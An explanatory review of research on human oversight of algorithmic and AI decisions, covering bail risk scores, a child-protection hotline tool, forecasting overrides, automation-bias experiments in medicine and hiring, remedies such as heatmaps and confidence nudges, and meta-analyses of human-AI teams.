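Randomisation makes it possible to compare judges who see the score with judges who don't, even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Judges without the score release 750 people, of whom 200 are arrested again. Judges with it release 720, of whom 190 are arrested again. The two groups contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released, so the judges with the score made 10 fewer mistaken releases. But they also released 530 people who stayed out of trouble, compared with 550 in the other group, so they made 20 more needless demands for bail. Overall, they made 10 more errors, a difference we can calculate without knowing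 either group's total number of errors.

In the real trial, the judges agreed with the score somewhat more often when they could see it:

| Score's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Release | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score made no significant difference to how often the judges were right. Nor did it help them choose which recommendations to override.

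No case was decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. The uncertainty comes from the cases in the last row, in which the judge required bail from someone the score recommended releasing. Even so, following the score alone would clearly have led to more needless bail requirements than the judges imposed. The judges' decisions were preferable if requiring bail needlessly is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. Below that ratio, the data couldn't show which was better.

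The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judges and more often required bail unnecessarily. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

### Why the two studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges do worse than an algorithm, while the Dane County study found that an algorithm does worse than judges. The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they were comparing how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. In Dane County, the score recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without it required bail in only 25%. A score that much stricter will tend to produce more needless bail even if it ranks people as well as the judges do. Raising its cut-off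 might remove much of its disadvantage.

The scores may also have differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool on local defendants and updated it several times. Dane County's tool, which other jurisdictions also use, seems to have worked poorly there. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. People with high scores for missing court dates missed them only slightly more often than people with low scores. In the full trial, 28% of defendants were arrested again when the judge had the score and 27% when the judge did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

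Danser and colleagues suggest another reason for the lack of effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the judge's bail decision. If so, even perfect predictions could not have reduced crime or missed court dates by much, although they could have spared people needless bail.

Decisions about parole may have more effect. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that people reoffended less when parole officers supervised them more closely than the algorithm recommended. This suggests that these overrides helped, but it doesn't prove that the officers picked the right people, because closer supervision might have reduced reoffending just as much among parolees chosen at random.

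### A hotline with faulty scores

The best evidence that people catch a system's mistakes on the job comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave staff on its child-protection hotline a tool that scored each reported family from 1 to 20 for the risk of harm, such as a child being removed from home. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

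The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs had been wrong. For example, database queries had returned zeros where a family had a history. So some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high, usually by a little. This gave researchers a natural experiment, because they could calculate what each score should have been and check whether staff had treated the faulty ones differently.

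*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Staff were apparently using the tool's scores and still rejecting some of the bad ones. In later work on the same fault, Chouldechova (2022) and her co-authors found that decisions moved closer to the algorithm's assessments after the tool arrived. This rules out the possibility that staff ignored the tool entirely, which could have produced the same pattern because their own reading of a case would often match the correct score.

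The conditions were unusually favourable to the reviewers. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could find the facts missing from the score. A radiologist checking a scan that a tool has wrongly marked as clear has no such second source. The study also measured whether staff departed from a faulty score, not what happened to the children.

Reviewers may also catch errors in one direction more readily than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where clerical mistakes had made some recommended sentences too high or too low. Judges tended to discount the ones that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with those that were too low.

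### Large and small changes to forecasts

Companies that forecast demand for their products can measure the value of overrides more easily. A planner who changes a computer's forecast from 1,000 units to 1,200 soon learns how many the company sold, and can compare both forecasts with that number. The company can observe demand whether or not the planner changes the forecast, unless the product sells out.

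Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests planners were too optimistic.

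This is probably because planners usually have a specific reason for making large changes. A planner who cuts a forecast by half may know that a major customer has just cancelled, which is the supply-chain equivalent of Meehl's broken-leg case. Small changes, such as adding 2%, may only be tinkering, which adds noise.

Later research on AI forecasts is less encouraging about large changes. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating Human Behaviour in Response to AI Recommendations for Judgemental Forecasting*, studied how planners at a large retailer changed AI forecasts. Large increases were common but often wrong, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. Overall, the changes made no significant difference to accuracy. A rule that lets planners make only large changes would therefore block small changes but still allow many mistaken increases.

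How often people override a score can also be informative, but not in every setting. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. Among the bail judges, how often they overrode the score had no clear relation to their skill.

### What was the expert trying to do?

All of these comparisons measure experts against a chosen outcome, such as arrests or sales. If an expert had a different goal, a sensible override can look like a mistake.

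Bail is one of the easier cases, because the law in the mid-Atlantic city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found no sign that the low-skill judges were trading accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

Sentencing is harder to assess because a judge may give a 19-year-old a short sentence out of mercy while expecting a high risk of reoffending. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), a study of felony cases, found that risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But if a judge departs from the score and the person reoffends, the record can't show whether the judge misjudged the risk or accepted it.

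Judges may also want to avoid blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime. A judge might then follow the algorithm without finding it persuasive, or detain someone against its advice because a mistaken release is more likely to make the news than a needless detention.

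On the child-protection hotline, the score measured only one thing staff had to consider. A worker might decline to investigate a high-risk family because a colleague had investigated it the week before. Anyone who later compared decisions with scores would count that as an override of a high-risk warning, unless the worker had recorded the reason.

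## Laboratory experiments: whether reviewers catch a model's errors

Records from courts and hotlines seldom show whether the system's advice was wrong when the reviewer saw it. In a laboratory, researchers can control when the advice is wrong. They give reviewers cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is wrong on some of them, and count how often the reviewers follow the wrong advice. Often the researchers write the advice themselves instead of using a real AI.

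Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or to miss something the system didn't flag, which they call an error of omission.

Counting how often people agree with wrong advice exaggerates the AI's influence, because some would have made the same mistake alone. A stricter measure counts only the correct judgements that people abandon after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but they abandoned correct judgements after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

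The researchers also estimated how far the AI pulled the experts' answers. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. In this experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. That is sensible when the two are about equally accurate, but it also means that a bad AI estimate moves a good expert estimate almost halfway towards it. Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more. They didn't abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did abandon them, their final answers were further from the truth.

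### An AI that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI breaks down (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). They played 40 recorded heart sounds to 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who classified each one as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

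The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the AI's. Requiring reviewers to answer first is called cognitive forcing. The hope is that people who have already worked through a case will treat the AI's answer as a second opinion.

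Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong, so participants were right only when they rejected one. They rejected 58% of the suggestions. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by rejecting every suggestion.

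The AI was a poor partner when it worked well, too. Following it throughout the first block would have given nine right answers out of ten, but participants averaged 8.1. Even if all of them caught its one mistake, they must have rejected about a fifth of its correct answers. In the other three blocks, participants did better with the AI than the AI did alone, but worse than people managed unaided. (The unaided figures come from the first answers of the group that judged first, and they stayed roughly level throughout.)

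So the pair did not outperform the AI alone when the AI was good (no synergy), or the reviewer alone when the AI was bad (no augmentation). We would expect this if reviewers move partway towards the AI's answer on every case, because their accuracy will then tend to fall between the AI's and their own. To beat both, they would have to rely on the AI more when it is right, and most of them couldn't tell when that was.

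The experiment gave no evidence that judging first helps. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52% and the other group 65%. This is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, because individual scores varied so much that a gap of this size between two groups of 24 could be chance.

Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. This self-doubt would be reasonable at first. If a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor should expect the AI to be right in eight out of nine disagreements. But it is a mistake to keep believing the 96% figure after a long run of disagreements.

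### Does experience protect radiologists?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, and a supposed AI suggested a rating for each. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

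| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the second kind wrong. But the researchers didn't measure how the radiologists did without the AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop.

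In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

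The exact numbers are unreliable because there were only about three readers at each level, but both experiments found that experience helped. The World Economic Forum's claim that automation bias affects experts as readily as novices therefore looks too strong, at least for errors of commission.

Experience may protect reviewers less well when a model misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience. They read the same 60 mammograms twice, six weeks apart, using a commercial AI tool only the second time. For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*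 (2026). Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

False marks had the opposite effect. On healthy mammograms where the tool had marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool gives each mark a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that had worried them before.

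Everyone used the tool in the second round, so both changes could also have happened because the readers became less inclined between rounds to call anything suspicious. That would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. A study in which half the readers started with the tool could settle this. The size of the drop is still worrying, because hospitals most need a reviewer for the scans that the tool has passed as clear.

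### Faulty advice from a language model

Unlike a mark on a scan, a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of this on 44 physicians in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

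Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then marked the answers for the diagnosis, the evidence given for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

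The group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with faulty advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of those with faulty advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, they lowered them there by about 23 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

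Zwaan and colleagues replied that any wrong information would have the same effect. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Evidence from breast screening partly supports their reply. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion that came from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human readers, and false alarms may be easier to overturn than missed cancers.

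If Zwaan and colleagues are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what the trial measured, but the patients in the faulty cases would be no better off. The name matters more when choosing a remedy, because a course on the weaknesses of AI may not achieve much if doctors are too ready to accept advice in general.

### When the results contradict the AI

The doctors in these experiments never found out whether they had been right, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave doctors immediate feedback to see if they would learn that an AI was wrong.

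In one experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

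The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the doctors gave 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

A second experiment, with 118 other doctors, used a drug that did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it, so the right rating was zero. The doctors rated it 68 for one group and 47 for the supposedly poor responders. The AI can't be responsible for the whole error, since even the lower rating was far above zero. People often credit the treatment when most patients recover anyway.

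The doctors' treatment choices limited the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. Bail records have the same selective-labels problem. But the doctors could still have compared the patients they treated, about 27 in the highly sensitive group and 17 in the other. The two groups recovered at the same rate on average.

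Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors also learn in practice to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their early decisions, but a less convincing one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 results.

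### Overseeing an AI that discriminates

European law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight does so in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024).

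The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to build two kinds of AI that predicted who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind used neither.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the AIs. The researchers told them whether their AI used gender and nationality, and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

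The professionals favoured women when they worked alone. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they favoured men when they used the generic AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory generic one.

The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. But the generic AI favoured the same gender whenever a man was paired with a woman, so even its slight influence reversed the professionals' overall preference.

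The professionals didn't need to detect the discrimination, because the researchers had told them about it, but they lacked a reason to act on it. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, and most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Their oversight did not meet the condition that Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions", and being better at spotting errors would not fix that.

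In a University of Washington hiring experiment, people agreed with a biased AI much more often, following its biased recommendations 90% of the time (Norton 2026, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*). The design probably explains much of the difference. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates, and that the four qualified ones had equal credentials. With nothing else to distinguish these candidates, participants lost nothing by following the AI. The European professionals assessed applicants who differed in age, income and interview score, and could apply their own preferences.

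### Training and warnings

Training is the most popular remedy but one of the least well tested. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice even after 20 hours of training. Such a course therefore doesn't fully protect people from a model's errors, but we can't tell whether it helped, because the study had no untrained group for comparison.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so training may not explain the gap. The cadets also appeared no more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

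A general warning may help even less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A warning that does make reviewers more suspicious will also lead them to change more correct outputs to incorrect ones.

### Explanations

Explanations can make reviewers less likely to catch errors, because a reason makes an answer look well founded even when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Effort matters even without explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's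 wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

The most encouraging result comes from breast imaging. Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI, and then with the AI plus a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw an altered rating before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026).

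Halving the rate is a large improvement, but heatmaps may be less helpful for catching real errors. The researchers changed the AI's rating, and the heatmap may still have highlighted whatever led the model to its original rating, in which case the mismatch would reveal the error. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty reading and may support the wrong rating. Reviewers also saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

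Other experiments found no such benefit. Showing the hiring and lending professionals how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade didn't make them more likely to reject the discriminatory AI. In an experiment that its researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Unlike a heatmap, which shows a radiologist where to look again, a general explanation of an algorithm gives people nothing to check in a particular case.

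### Confidence signals

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). This is meant to direct their attention to doubtful cases rather than to every case.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a nudge could reduce physicians' automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. For half of the physicians, the nudge added a note on ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

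Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The uncertainty range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or large. This is still the best evidence that an intervention can help people handle faulty advice from language models.

The effect may come more from the three other models than from psychology. A red light signals that the advice is probably wrong, which is much of what the physician was supposed to determine. The researchers also inserted the errors by hand, and other models may detect those more easily than errors a model makes on its own. If all the models share a gap in their training, the light will be green when the advice is wrong. Before using such a signal, a hospital would need to test it on ChatGPT's natural errors.

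The trial tested both parts of the nudge together against no nudge, so it's unclear whether the accuracy note contributed anything. The heart-sound experiment suggests such notes can backfire, since the 96% accuracy figure participants read at the start stopped being true within a few minutes.

### Judging first

*Trusting the Tool* notes that in earlier studies, making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Neither the heart-sound experiment nor the mammography study with heatmaps found this. When Pesapane's radiologists gave their own rating first and then saw an altered AI rating without a heatmap, they changed a correct rating to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases. That is barely lower than the 36.1% of cases in which they went along with the AI when they saw its rating first. The 36.1% may also include ratings that the radiologists would have got wrong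 anyway, in which case judging first helped even less.

Recording their own judgement doesn't give people any new reason to trust it over the AI's. If they believe the AI is more accurate, they will still defer to it. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or had been more confident when working alone.

Judging first does have a use that none of these experiments tested. It leaves a record of how often reviewers and the AI disagree before either has influenced the other. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and the reviewer in a share *h*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then for a yes-or-no question they will disagree in a share

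*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)

A reviewer who is right 75% of the time would disagree with the AI in 27% of cases when the AI is 96% accurate, and in 45% when its accuracy drops to 60%. Over ten cases, the drop would mean four or five disagreements instead of about three, a change a busy doctor could easily miss. Over 200 cases, disagreements would rise from 54 to 90, and a hospital that kept count would notice the increase. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can track many cases at once.

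### What a laboratory leaves out

Researchers plant far more errors than a working system would make. The supposed AI in the first mammography experiment was wrong on 30% of the test cases, and half of the cases given to the physicians in Pakistan contained errors. Researchers use such high rates because, if a tool erred on 1% of scans, each radiologist would have to read 1,000 to see ten mistakes. Frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious, so reviewers may do worse in practice, where months can pass without an obvious failure.

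The mix of cases is artificial too. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane's study showed cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that computer aids reduce this problem when they are accurate but increase missed cancers when they are not.

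Other differences could make reviewers look worse in the laboratory than they are in practice. Participants judged an isolated heart sound without examining the patient, or treated a disease that doesn't exist. They had little of the side information that helped the child-protection workers reject faulty scores. Their wrong answers also harmed no patients, and they didn't have to explain them to a family. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the strength of automation bias.

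These experiments are therefore useful for showing that wrong advice changes experts' decisions, and for comparing remedies. But their percentages can't be used in the break-even formula for a real hospital, because the share of errors caught depends heavily on the task and on how often the AI fails.

A trial in real clinics found less sign of a problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison didn't measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the physicians caught.

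## Comparative trials: the expert, the AI and the two together

The laboratory experiments showed that wrong advice can mislead experts. Trials that test the expert, the AI and the two together on the same cases can show whether reviewers still improve on the AI overall.

### Why a trial needs three arms

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds.

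| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by 9 points on the birds, so both tasks show augmentation. Only the bird task shows synergy, because on the hotel reviews the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. Without the AI-alone arm, the hotel reviews would have looked like the greater success.

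Leaving out the people-alone arm can also mislead. When the AI failed in the heart-sound experiment, participants using it did better than the AI alone but worse than people working unaided. A trial that compared them only with the AI would have made the pairing look useful.

### The average across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

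The statistic *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 means people with AI average about 65, and a typical person with AI beats about 70% of those without it. A *g* of −0.35 means a person and an AI working together score about 3.5 points less than the better of the two alone.

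The second figure rests on much less evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 of the 451 experiments, include the AI working alone. The other 91% can't show whether the person improved on the AI.

The same three researchers had found a similar pattern two years earlier, with almost entirely different studies:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
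| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 (171 with AI alone) |
| Pair compared with person alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

The loss looks larger in 2026, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this could be chance. It also shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments.

Comparing the pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the pair, because the higher score is usually partly luck. If a person and an AI are equally accurate and each measured score is typically off by 2 points, the higher score will overstate their true accuracy by about 1 point on average. This may explain some of the pair's measured loss, mainly in small experiments where the person and the AI are close in accuracy.

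The average is also a poor guide to any particular workplace, because more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments measured speed, accuracy and creative quality, and their participants ranged from professionals to people doing small paid tasks online. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

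AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis. GPT models searched for papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did an auditing agent built on a Claude model. The auditor agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks would reveal a common error, but a sample of 30 would miss an error that affects one paper in 50 about half the time.

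### When people improve on the AI

In the 2024 analysis, the pair did better than either the person or the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a human reviewer does.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The hotel and bird figures fit this explanation. Assume that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and that people kept their answer whenever both were right. On the hotel reviews, they then picked the right side in about 60% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right, while always siding with the AI would have been right in 69%. On the birds they picked the right side in about 86%, compared with 61%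 if they had always trusted themselves. (Some participants also saw a note on how accurate the AI was with that kind of case, which may have helped.)

This weakens the case for human review as a way to improve accuracy, because AI is overtaking experts on more and more tasks. It is also consistent with the break-even rule, which says that as the AI gets more accurate, the reviewer can make fewer mistakes before review stops improving accuracy.

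The results also depended on the kind of task. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). Checking an AI's output is usually a task of this kind. Pairs seemed to do better than either alone when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance.

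In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better against both standards when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show whether this helped. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link for synergy.

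These results are only suggestive. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in several other ways. The researchers also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so some will look important by chance.

### Radiologists who knew more than the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, came close to testing the usual argument for keeping an expert. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the round, also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, or both. The AI did not have the history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

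The researchers took the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By that standard the AI, with an AUC of 0.85, was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's predictions with the participants' unaided estimates reached an AUC of 0.88, so those estimates added useful information.

The patient's history brought their estimates about 4% closer to the correct answers. Seeing the AI's predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to those predictions, but on average no closer to the correct answers.

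Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is giving the AI too little weight. Express the chance of disease as odds, so that 20% is 1 to 4. The AI's evidence should multiply those odds by some factor. In logarithms,

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's factor) + *d* × log(own odds)

If someone combines the evidence correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by 8. The correct result is odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would arrive at about 34%.

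The second mistake is double counting. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their opinions overlap. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has the condition, while the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. That should probably lower the radiologist's estimate. But a radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source will compare its 30% with the usual 10% and become more worried. The researchers estimate that this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and the AI did make them less accurate in those assessments.

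The AI helped when it confidently predicted that a disease was absent and did harm when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. These effects roughly cancelled out.

The radiologists relied on the AI too little on average, whereas people in the automation bias experiments relied on it too much. These findings are compatible, because a radiologist can give good predictions too little weight and still follow a bad one. The difference may also come from how the AI presented its answer, since Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities and those in the first mammography experiment saw a definite rating.

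The study's main weakness is its age. The AI is an academic model from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI. The answers counted as correct are also expert opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses, although the results held under several other definitions of a correct answer.

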